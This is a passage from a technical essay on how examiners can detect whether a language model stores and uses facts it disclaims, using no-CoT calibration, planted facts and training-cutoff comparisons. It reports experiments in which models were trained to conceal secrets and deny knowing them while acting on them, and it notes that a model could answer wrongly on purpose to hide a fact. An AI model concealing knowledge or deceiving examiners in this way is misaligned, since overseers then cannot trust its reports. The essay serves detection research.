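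In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) measured how well models derive answers from the prompt without writing out their reasoning. They gave models short systems of equations, such as one that sets *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21 and asks for 3*da* − 79. The solution takes four operations on values that exist only in the prompt, so recall cannot help. Answering immediately, DeepSeek V3 got 31% right and Kimi K2 got 18%. The bridge task needs only one addition and one subtraction, so both models would probably do better on it.

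When Brauer and colleagues added "filler", such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, accuracy rose to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and 36% for Kimi K2. The dots contain no information, but the model does some computation at each one and can use the results later.

The researchers could see the derivation in the models' internal activity. They used the logit lens, which translates each layer's state into the word or number it most strongly predicts. Even without filler, DeepSeek V3's lower layers represented the starting values and its upper layers the answer. With filler, the same intermediate values appeared in the same order but were spread over the dots. To test whether the model used these values, they copied its internal state at the dots from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different middle value. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the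 model gave the answer to the problem the state was copied from.

Brauer and colleagues also describe Ryan Greenblatt's tests on questions that require stored facts. Greenblatt found that recent commercial models benefit from filler without being trained to use it. For Gemini 3 Pro, including the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler raised accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Silent reasoning from memory was by then common enough to weaken the no-CoT control, even for premises that aren't in the prompt.

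*Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions, reports that when models could answer every component question, they still got only about 60% of the full questions right on average if they answered without written reasoning.

### Models of late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models. In a LessWrong post, Subramani describes giving new multi-hop questions to Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and telling both to begin with the answer. In one question, the models had to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Other versions replaced "Belgrade" with longer descriptions of the city.

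| How the question identified Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 runs of a single question, so it is weak evidence about other questions of the same length. Subramani roughly estimates that when some of the facts are fairly rare, Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three. Subramani had just made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

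These questions still require facts from memory, and scores are higher when the premises are in the prompt. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports results for 37 benchmarks on which the model had to answer without written reasoning. On GSM1k, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems, Astra scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 84%. On a lookup task with chains of up to ten links, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The bridge task is about as hard as an easy GSM1k problem, so Astra immediately answering 63 is hardly any evidence of recall.

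The same post tries to summarise this ability as a time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. It gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour for Astra, compared with a published estimate of 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. But Astra solved at least 98% of the problems on ten benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve. To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. One commenter objected that Astra might well score above zero on tasks of two to four hours.

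A single horizon, even an exact one, would be of limited use to an examiner because Astra's ability is so uneven. The model scored 15% on KenKen number puzzles and 31% on sudoku, though both take people far less than an hour. The examiner needs to know how the model does on bridge tasks, which don't resemble sudoku.

### How much reasoning fits in one pass

A model can derive only so much without writing out its reasoning. An ordinary transformer produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token, information passes through the layers once, from first to last. To feed a result back into the first layer, the model has to write a token and read it back, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through written text.

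Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between steps that people can interpret, such as written tokens. The length is the number of simple operations that must happen one after another, so operations that can run in parallel count as one. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the totals.

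For Google's Gemma 3 27B and a text of *T* tokens, they calculate an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*

At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text's length adds only 20, so a long prompt hardly raises the limit on serial reasoning, though it allows more parallel computation.

The depth of 11,662 counts elementary operations on single numbers inside the network. Even a simple inference may use a great many of these, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning. It is also an upper bound, and the model may not have learned to use most of the depth. The bridge task is clearly within the bound, but nobody can tell from the bound how many linked dates would exceed it.

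Other designs can have much higher limits. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a whole block of text over many rounds instead of writing it token by token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 608,016 if people can't interpret the intermediate rounds and 23,571 if they can, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a related measure and predicts that it will grow slowly as ordinary transformers get larger but may jump with designs that reason without text.

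Astra is a looped transformer, which means it runs some of its layers more than once. Subramani notes that its serial depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet it does much better on multi-hop questions than that difference suggests. One hypothesis in the post is that looping gives the model several chances to look up facts stored in early layers. Nobody has confirmed this, but the comparison is a good reason to measure silent derivation instead of inferring it from a model's architecture.

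### Losing written reasoning also hurts recall

Written reasoning helps models recall facts as well as derive them, so a model that has the year stored can still usually solve the bridge task when it writes out its reasoning and usually fail when it can't. An examiner can therefore make the opposite mistake of concluding from this drop that the model had been deriving the year in writing.

Gekhman and colleagues, who found this effect, tested its causes with models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. In one test, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

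The researchers also took the facts that the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and listed the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by whether the model got a question right at least once in many attempts. For example, the model named the wrong person when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt contained the related facts from its list, but not when the prompt contained meaningless text of the same length.

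A benefit from filler doesn't show whether a model recalled a fact or derived it, either. In experiments by Brauer and colleagues, filler dots helped DeepSeek V3 solve equations from the prompt, but they also raised its score from 54% to about 72% on questions that required one stored fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.

The examiner sets matched underivable tasks with and without written reasoning. Suppose the model solves 55% of them with written reasoning and 35% without. The model can't be deriving these answers from the prompt, so the 20-point drop estimates how much the ban on writing interferes with recall. If its score on the original tasks falls by 60 points, from 98% to 38%, poorer recall is unlikely to explain the whole drop, and the model had probably been deriving some of the answers in writing.

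Written reasoning can help a model recall a fact, so the examiner should allow it for both the direct question and the dependent task, or for neither. If it was allowed only on the dependent task, the model may have needed it to recall the year. The disclaimer could then have been sincere, because the model couldn't recall the year when asked directly.

### Calibrating against silent derivation

The value of an immediate answer depends on how often the model can derive it silently, so the examiner should measure that rate. The simplest way is to write tasks of the same form about bridges that don't exist. For example, the examiner could tell the model that the Velmar Bridge opened six years after a 1928 election and ask for the bridge's age in 2000. The model can't have stored the Velmar Bridge's opening year, so an immediate answer of 66 comes from silent derivation or a guess.

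Let *d* be the share of these invented tasks that the model gets right at once, and let *h* be the share it would get right if it had the year stored. A correct immediate answer then multiplies the odds that the model has the disclaimed fact by

*h* / *d*

Because *h* can't exceed 1, the factor can't exceed 1/*d*. If the model silently derives 97% of the invented answers (*d* = 0.97), a correct answer multiplies the odds by at most 1.03. If it derives only 10%, the factor can be as high as 10.

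The examiner can estimate *h* with the same form of task, using famous bridges whose opening years the model readily states. This second measurement is necessary because a model that has stored the year may work from the premises instead and make a mistake.

If *d* is too high, the examiner can lower it by lengthening the derivation. The prompt might say that the library opened two years after the election, the station five years before the library, and so on through a dozen buildings, with the Harrow Bridge last. A model that lacks the year has to work through the whole chain, but a model that has it still needs only one subtraction. Invented results for two lengths might look like this:

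| Steps in the derivation | Invented bridges, *d* | Famous bridges, *h* | Factor for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 98% | 1.02 |
| 12 | 12% | 72% | 6 |

The longer version has an advantage over the matched underivable task because its prompt is complete, which gives the model less reason to refuse. But the chain may have to be very long for the strongest models, since Astra made no mistakes on lookups with ten links.

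A wrong answer is weaker evidence in the other direction. With the figures for twelve steps, it multiplies the odds by 28/88, or about a third. A model trained to conceal the year could also answer wrongly on purpose, and the mistake would look natural on a task this hard.

The rate *d* has a margin of error too. If the examiner measured 12% on 200 invented bridges, the 95% interval runs from about 7.5% to 16.5%, so the factor of 6 could be anywhere from 4.4 to 9.6 even if *h* were exact. Running the Harrow Bridge prompt a hundred times doesn't narrow that range, because every run uses the same chain of dates, and if that chain happens to be easy, it will be easy each time.

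With many disclaimed facts, the examiner can estimate the share *r* that the model has stored. If *a* is its rate of correct immediate answers on the dependent tasks, then *a* = *rh* + (1 − *r*)*d*, so

*r* = (*a* − *d*) / (*h* − *d*)

Suppose the model gets 40% of the twelve-step tasks right. Then *r* = 0.28/0.60, or about 0.47. The derivability audit's formula would give 0.32, because it assumes that a model with the fact always answers correctly. Disclaimed facts are usually more obscure than the Golden Gate Bridge, so the true *h* for them is probably below 72%, which would make *r* higher still.

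Invented names can bias the calibration, since unfamiliar names alone lowered accuracy for one of the models in the MemoReason tests. If a model reasons slightly worse about the Velmar Bridge than about a real one, *d* is too low and the evidence for recall looks stronger than it is. Ordinary-sounding names, and real places too minor for anyone to have recorded the date, should reduce the problem. The numbers should also be the same size as in the real task, and the premises should be in the same order.

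The examiner should repeat the calibration for every model. GPT-5.5 and Astra came out within the same year, but GPT-5.5 got a chain of lookups wrong more than a third of the time, while Astra never got it wrong.

### Keeping reasoning out of the answer

All of this assumes that the model answers without writing out any reasoning first. Some models, including those in Gekhman and colleagues' study, let the user switch reasoning off. Brauer and colleagues suppressed it in Kimi K2.5 by starting the reply with an empty reasoning block. Other models may offer no such control. Subramani suspects that reasoning is hard to turn off completely in Claude models.

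An examiner who instructs a model not to reason also needs to check that it complied. Many commercial services report how many tokens a model spent on hidden reasoning, and both studies of Astra confirmed that this number was zero, in one case for all 71,000 samples. The examiner has to trust the developer's count unless the model is open-weight, in which case anyone running it can see every token it produces.

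A model may also include reasoning in its answer. When asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Johansson was born, it may reply "1984, United States", which states the intermediate step. Yang and colleagues excluded such replies, along with those that listed several candidates. They also phrased the questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences, because models trained to follow instructions tend to explain their answers. In the bridge task, the examiner can require the reply to begin with the age and discard any that doesn't. An explanation after the age is acceptable because the model has already given its answer.

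Text with no bearing on the question can still help a model answer it. When Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples with dots, it produced its own dots in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%. A polite opening sentence could conceivably have a similar effect, so the examiner should not allow one.

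Prompt layout matters for the same reason. In those experiments, filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. An examiner who puts a paragraph of formatting rules after the question may give the model extra tokens in which to derive the year. It is safer to put the rules first and end with the question, and to use the same layout for the invented bridges.

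## Planting the fact by training and comparing a model that lacks it

With all the earlier controls, the examiner has to infer whether the model has stored the year. An experimenter who can train the model can settle that in advance. A *planted fact* is a fact, often an invented one, that experimenters train into a model.

Suppose an experimenter trains two copies of a model on documents that differ only in the Harrow Bridge's opening year, which is 1937 for the first copy and 1949 for the second. The experimenter then gives both copies the same matched underivable task, asking for the bridge's age in 2000 and telling them only that it opened after the mayor's election. If the first copy answers 63 and the second answers 51, the difference must come from the weights, because anything the copies could work out from the same prompt would lead to the same age.

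The copy with the wrong year, 1949, is a better comparison than an untrained copy because it was trained on just as much text about the bridge as the 1937 copy. An untrained copy has seen no text about the bridge, so it might refuse more often for reasons unrelated to the year.

The design also removes the need to measure the guessing baseline separately. Let *r* be the share of tasks on which a copy recalls its own year, and let *g* be the average chance that a copy without a memory of the year guesses one particular age of the two. Averaged over both copies,

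answers matching the copy's own year = *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*

answers matching the other copy's year = (1 − *r*)*g*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *r*. If 58% of answers match a copy's own year and 3% match the other's, the copies recalled the year on 55% of the tasks. This assumes that both copies recall equally often and always subtract correctly. If the copies make subtraction mistakes, the estimate of *r* is too low.

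By planting facts, an experimenter can measure quantities that would have to be assumed with the other controls. If the 1949 copy gets a prompt whose premises imply 1937, the share of its answers that are 63 shows how often it follows the premises over its memory. The experimenter can also test whether a model derives a disclaimed fact from other stored facts. One copy could be trained on a report of the bridge's fiftieth anniversary in 1987 but never on the opening year. If it disclaims the year and then answers 63, it has derived the year from other information in its weights.

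### A model that knows the user's gender and denies it

The gender model of Cywiński and colleagues shows the full pattern of denial followed by use. They started from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and made one version for female users and one for male users. They trained each version on 500 examples in which a user asks a personal question and the answer fits one gender. When the user asks about daily iron needs, for example, the answer is 18 mg in the female version's training data and 8 mg in the male version's. No answer states the user's gender, although the iron answers do mention what "most women" and "most men" need. The model has to infer the gender from the pattern.

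The researchers used another 150 examples to train the model to refuse when users asked what their own gender was. The model often confused "my gender" with "your gender", so they added 75 examples in which it explains that an AI has no gender. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, because training on a small, narrow dataset can leave artificial biases in a model's internal activity.

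The test consisted of 400 questions with two options, such as which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. The original model scored near chance. The researchers also tested it after a sentence telling it the user's gender, and the trained model scored about as well as this told model. The told model's score is an upper bound, because its mistakes come from not knowing about other subjects, such as iron or chromosomes. Without that bound, an examiner might interpret every wrong answer from the trained model as a failure to store the user's gender.

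This experiment firmly rules out in-context rederivation. The female and male versions must give opposite answers to the same questions, so no clue in the wording could help both.

It is less clear what the model stored. One test question asks whether the user's recommended iron intake is above 15 mg or around 8 mg, and the training data covered iron. A model could answer this by remembering the 18 mg figure for iron, without having concluded that the user is a woman. Either way the information comes from the weights, but "I have no information about your gender" is false only if the model can infer the gender from what it stored. Separate scores for topics that never appeared in training would show how far the model had generalised.

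The original model also lacks both the secret and the training to deny it, so comparing it with the trained model does not separate the effects of the two. A third model, trained on neutral advice and trained to refuse questions about gender, would separate them. The denials contain no information about the user, so they probably did not raise the scores on the two-option questions. But training to deny could change the results considerably in a test that lets the model refuse.

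Cywiński and colleagues built two other kinds of secret-keeping model. One learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", from 300 conversations that never contain the word. The other, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, received its secret in the prompt as an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. It learned to follow instructions such as "reply in Polish" while refusing to reveal or decode them. Llama could already decode some Base64 before this training.

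Like the gender model, the Base64 model conceals something and acts on it, but what it conceals comes from the prompt. The encoded instruction is already in its context when it refuses, whereas a model that derives the Harrow Bridge's year receives the premises only after its disclaimer. Showing that a model derived a fact from context therefore rules out concealment only if that context was missing when the model gave the disclaimer.

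### Planting a fact with documents

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of teaching models a false fact, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450°F. They planted 24 such facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

In synthetic document finetuning, another model wrote tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treated the fact as true. The tested model then trained on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For the second method, prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the researchers used the most effective one. The third method, weight editing, directly changed an association stored in the model, for example by replacing 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes.

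The researchers then set tasks that never mentioned the planted fact:

| Test | Example for the cake fact |
|---|---|
| Downstream task | Build a web page with a sample baking recipe |
| Causal implication | Describe temperature safety rules for a commercial bakery |
| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from several assumptions) | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment |

Training on documents and prompting both led models to act on most of the planted facts, though less so on claims that contradict basic science, such as a new law of gravity. Weight editing mostly failed. The prompted model's success is little evidence of recall, because the fact was in its prompt. Like the told model in the gender experiment, the prompted model shows that a model with the fact can do the task. The document-trained model could get the fact only from its weights. When a second model argued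 against the planted fact over four turns, the prompted models often gave it up, while the document-trained models usually kept it.

Weight editing failed, often planting one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. When Slocum and colleagues replaced varied training documents with paraphrases of a single description, the models did about as well on direct questions but worse on the indirect tasks. A model can therefore repeat a fact that it seldom uses. If a planted fact has no effect on a dependent task, the experimenter should first suspect shallow planting. Models typically began to act on the planted facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

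A model that had not been trained to conceal anything also used a claim that it could identify as false. It had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used this law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. An overseer who saw only these two responses might suspect deception, but the two prompts may have drawn on different parts of what the model had learned.

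The results on recent events come closest to an ordinary disclaimer. Some of the planted facts concerned events after the model's original training data ended, such as a claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Asked about these events directly, the original model declined about half the time, saying that the event came after its knowledge cutoff. After training on documents about the events, the models still declined 20% of the time. Nobody had trained them to deny anything, so they had probably kept a general tendency to decline questions about recent dates, as the small models in Yue and Vance's experiments refused whole types of question regardless of what they had stored.

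Slocum and colleagues left these refusals out of their scores, which was reasonable for measuring belief, but the refusals are the cases of most interest here. The researchers did not report whether the models used the facts in tasks after declining to state them, and some of the refusals may have occurred because the planting did not work.

### Why the planted value should be surprising

The recent events also show how a plausible planted fact can ruin a comparison, because the original model often favoured the planted versions already. If a model gives the planted version 80% of the time before training on it, perfect planting can raise the score by only 20 percentage points. A single answer that agrees with the planted version then multiplies the odds that the model has stored it by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the model gives that version only 1% of the time before training, the factor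 can be as high as 100.

But surprising facts are harder to plant. Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability the original model gave each false claim. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of how well the planting worked. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success much less well.

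The best value to plant is therefore plausible but hard to guess. An opening year of 1949 for the Harrow Bridge is credible, yet a solver without the fact would rarely pick it. A steel suspension bridge that opened in 1611 would be just as hard to guess, but the model might reject it. An exact opening date is better than a year, since even a solver that knew the year would have about one chance in 365 of guessing the day. A yes-or-no fact can't be both plausible and hard to guess, because with only two options, an answer is hard to guess only if it seems unlikely. Experimenters should instead plant numbers, names and dates, and choose two values of about equal plausibility for the two copies.

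The training documents should not treat the value as remarkable. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages. Asking a model trained on them whether it had any surprising beliefs often brought out the planted fact.

### Twin models with and without the outcomes

Zhang and Stadie, who had proved that forecasting scores alone can't reveal how much a model remembers, trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on the same 95 million tokens, mostly Wikipedia text. They inserted news-style documents about forecasting questions that had already been settled. One copy got documents that stated the outcomes, and the other got the same documents with the outcomes removed, so the researchers knew which copy had been given the outcomes in this training.

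They checked the documents with a form of derivability audit. For each question, another model had to answer correctly from the version that included the outcome and fail to answer from the version that omitted it. Both copies of the trained model were therefore trained on documents about the same topics, but only one learned the outcomes.

The researchers used 988 questions, leaving out those the original model already answered correctly with confidence. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. They then read each copy's probability for each question from the relative likelihood of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, so neither copy could refuse or write out any reasoning.

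The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The gain in the table is how much the stated outcomes reduced this score. The last column gives the researchers' estimate of how far the documents moved the forecast from its original value towards the true outcome.

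| Documents per question | Gain in Brier score | Distance moved towards the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.003 | – |
| 1 | about 0.01 | 24% |
| 16 | about 0.04 | 33% |
| 64 | 0.063 | 42% |

The result at a dose of zero is within the range expected from chance. Training on stated outcomes did not make the model a better forecaster in general, so the gains on the other questions come from the documents about those questions. Because the researchers assigned the doses at random, easier questions can't explain the rise either.

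Partial memory can improve a score more than these distances suggest. If a model moves its forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome, the remaining error is (1 − *w*)² of the original error *b*, so the gain is

*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b* *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a model without the outcome gives a 50% chance to an event that happened. Moving the forecast 42% of the way to certainty raises it to 71% and lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.084, a reduction of about two thirds. A model at 71% has still not recalled the outcome in a form it could state with confidence. If asked directly, it might well answer that it is unsure, which would be fairly accurate.

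The gains were largest where the copy without the outcomes had been most wrong. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. But forecasts on the hardest questions moved only 16% of the way to the outcome, compared with about half on easier ones. This fits the advice about surprising values, since the model learns a surprising fact less readily but what it does learn is easier to detect.

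The copy trained on documents with the outcomes removed beat the original model by 0.036 on the questions those documents covered. Averaged over the injected questions, including the outcomes added only 0.024. Without the outcome-free copy, an experimenter would have compared the copy trained with the outcomes to the original model and attributed both gains to remembered outcomes. The equivalent mistake with the Harrow Bridge would be to count everything a model learns from reading about bridges as knowledge of the opening year.

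Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the copy that learned them became more inclined to answer "no" in general, which lowered its scores on later questions. Randomly swapping values between the two copies, as in the 1937 and 1949 design, largely avoids this problem.

Both copies came from one model through light further training, which may not resemble how a model first learns facts. Zhang and Stadie therefore also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models trained from scratch in pairs. In each pair, one model's training data included benchmark questions and answers a known number of times, and the other's did not. For the pair with 8 billion parameters, one exposure added about 1 percentage point of accuracy, 16 added 21 points and 256 added 40. The two models still differed by 2.2 points on questions with no exposures, so even a closely matched comparison model needs to be tested on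 tasks for which neither model has the fact.

### The same document with two different values

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a design very close to the 1937 and 1949 one across many facts. It studies CLIK, a network that reads a document and produces a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for another model. With the adapter, that model can answer questions about the document without seeing it. Every adapter is applied to the same unchanged model, Qwen3-4B, so two adapters differ only in what CLIK encoded from their documents.

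For each test, the researchers made two copies of a passage, replacing one fact with a different made-up name, number or date in each. They produced an adapter from each copy and asked the same question with each adapter.

| How the model received the document | Own value | Both copies right | Other copy's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| CLIK adapter | 72.5% | 56.3% | 0.5% |
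| In the prompt | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.2% |

Subtracting the last column from the first, as in the formula for the two bridges, gives a recall rate of 72% for the CLIK adapters. A document's adapter was 145 times as likely as the other adapter to answer with that document's value, which is far stronger evidence than any control on an ordinary model can give. Because the values were made up, the guessing baseline also stayed below half a percent.

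The adapters worked less well when a document contradicted a well-known fact, such as the location of a famous landmark. In those cases, the model gave the document's version 56% of the time and the original fact 32%. Planting facts about invented bridges avoids this conflict. If an experimenter instead plants 1949 as the opening year of a real bridge that the model already associates with 1937, some answers of 63 will come from the 1937 date it learned in ordinary training.

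Zhong and colleagues tested whether their models had stored the changed fact by asking for it directly. They didn't test whether the models used the fact in a task that depends on it, and none of the models disclaimed anything.

### From planted facts to ordinary ones

These experiments show that a model can store a fact, deny knowing it and still act on it, and that comparing the model with a copy that lacks the fact can reveal where the fact came from. They don't show how often ordinary models store and use a fact they disclaim, and there are several reasons to expect that rate to differ from the rate in the experiments.

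Models recall planted facts too easily. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on false information about Relyvrio, a drug for motor neurone disease, mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and a special marker to the start of each synthetic document reduced these unprompted mentions but did not eliminate them. A model that mentions a fact unprompted hardly needs a retrieval cue, so it will probably do better on a task that depends on the fact than a model that read it once or twice among trillions of words. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, a single document produced small gains, which also suggests that success rates after training on thousands of documents are a poor guide to success rates for obscure facts.

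Training on a narrow subject also changes the model in ways that ordinary learning may not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained this way, including 20 with planted false facts and six of the models that keep a secret word. It found that comparing such a model's internal activity with that of the original reveals what the training was about. This matters most for methods that search a model's internal activity, because these methods may look more effective on planted facts than on ordinary ones.

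Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report a more direct problem for disclaimers in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*. They made 25 versions of a small model, each with one planted fact, and found that the versions had become worse at distinguishing real names from fictional ones, including invented names such as the "Ondari River". Such a model may be less ready to say that it has never heard of an invented bridge, regardless of which facts it has stored. Two copies with different planted years should share this damage, so comparing them is still valid, but comparing either with the original model may not be.

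Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment gives reason to distrust a model's account of its own sources. They trained a model to treat any false fact in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew, then rewarded it in further training for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. The model often presented the fact as established knowledge and sometimes invented authorities to support it. Events after its training cutoff were an exception. The model had no earlier knowledge of them and tended to attribute them to the prompt. Training can therefore make a fact from the prompt look recalled, and it can also make a stored fact look unknown. They also caution that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model believes a fact or is going along with it.

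Trained denials are probably the least realistic part of these experiments. The gender model learned to refuse from 150 examples of one kind of question, and it would probably refuse whether or not it had inferred the gender. An ordinary disclaimer may instead depend on how strongly the model has memorized the fact. Casademunt and colleagues argue that models trained to conceal may be poor stand-ins for natural dishonesty, partly because the training can produce a narrow change that is unusually easy to detect.

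The censored Chinese models that the researchers studied instead are more realistic because no experimenter planted the facts or designed the denials, but they allow less experimental control. The researchers took the true facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, keeping only those that appeared in at least three of its 20 answers and that another model had verified. These answers establish what is true, but they can't show what the censored model would have answered if it had never been trained on text about the Tiananmen protests, which is what a comparison model is for. The researchers also chose the questions on which one censored model had been least accurate, so the rate of false answers doesn't represent the model's behaviour in general.

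An experimenter could combine the strengths of both approaches by planting facts without training the model to disclaim them. The experimenter would train two copies of a model on a few ordinary-looking documents about each of 200 invented bridges, giving each bridge a different opening year in each copy's documents. They would then ask each copy for every year, keep only the bridges whose years that copy disclaimed, and set the underivable tasks in a fresh conversation.

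If each copy disclaimed 20% of the years, as Slocum and colleagues' models did for recent events, the two copies would supply about 80 tasks. If 40% of the answers matched the copy's own year and 2% matched the other's, the copies would have recalled 38% of the years they disclaimed, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Even this result would not show that the disclaimers were dishonest, because the task might have brought up a year that the direct question did not.

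## Training cutoffs as natural experiments

Few people outside AI companies can train two copies of a leading model, but companies release models whose training data end at different dates. Suppose the Harrow Bridge closed for repairs in November 2024. A model with a training cutoff of September 2024 can't have stored the closure, while one with a cutoff of January 2025 may have. An examiner can therefore ask both models about the closure and compare their answers without having to train a model. Economists call this kind of unplanned comparison a natural experiment.

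The examiner usually asks for a forecast, telling both models to answer as if it were January 2023 and asking how likely the bridge is to close by the end of 2024. If the model with the later cutoff does better on many such questions, it may be using outcomes it was told to ignore. But a model can also forecast correctly from evidence available in January 2023, such as cracks that engineers had already found in the cables. That is the rival explanation here, as derivation from the premises is in the task about the bridge's age.

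### Telling a model to ignore what happened

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (January 2026), Li and colleagues tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Every model could have stored the outcomes of 201 questions, which were settled before April 2024, the earliest of the models' training cutoffs. The other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff, January 2025, so none of the models could have stored those outcomes. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They reasoned that if the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups.

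They measured performance with the Brier score, the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. If a model gives the bridge an 80% chance of closing, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bridge closes and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays open.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. The remaining gap averaged 0.086 for the three models trained for reasoning and 0.064 for the other six. The instruction closed the largest share of the gap on business questions (91%) and the smallest on politics and geopolitics (33%). The researchers suggest that models store widely reported events, such as elections, more firmly.

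When the models reasoned in writing under the instruction, the gaps were still 0.097 and 0.067. Yet an automatic check found that over 98% of the reasoning mentioned nothing from after the pretended date, and human reviewers agreed with the check on 94% of a sample of 36. An audit of written claims, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, would have found little wrong with these forecasts.

A single forecast seldom shows whether a model used judgement or memory. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, one Gemini model reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10% to 20% as a rough starting point, and answered 4%. That low figure could come from either. A different Gemini model expressed certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited the votes of national parliaments that had ratified the accession. Li and colleagues count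 those votes as knowledge from after the pretended date, so memory is a much better explanation for this forecast.

### Were the later questions harder?

The models might have done worse on the later questions because those questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked this with questions from the last three months of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions settled after both cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was not the better forecaster in general. Each model's score also worsened around its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers give no margin of error for any of these differences.

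They also looked at human forecasters on Metaculus, using only predictions from the first two weeks after each question opened. People scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, so the two groups were about equally hard for them. The researchers compare this difference of 0.011 with a gap of about 0.13 for the models. That seems to be the gap without the instruction, because the gaps they report with it average about 0.07, which is still about six times the human difference.

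The models had to pretend it was January 2023 for every question, so questions settled in late 2023 were less than a year ahead, while those settled in 2025 were more than two years ahead. Even a model that followed this instruction perfectly would probably do worse on the more distant questions. The human scores don't show how much this matters, because people made their forecasts soon after each question opened. The comparison on late-2024 questions avoids the problem because both models had to forecast equally far ahead.

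### Honest knowledge near the cutoff

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (August 2026), Zhang and Stadie raised a more general objection to comparing scores from before and after a cutoff. A model legitimately has more information about times near its cutoff, because its training data cover them densely and become outdated afterwards. Suppose a model's training data include reports from October 2024 that engineers had condemned the Harrow Bridge's cables. The model could predict the bridge's closure that November even if the data included no report of the closure. It would do worse on a closure in 2026, because it would have no recent reports to use. Its scores would fall after the cutoff even if it had memorised no outcomes. Zhang and Stadie call this effect "recency" and use "leakage" for the improvement that comes from memorised outcomes.

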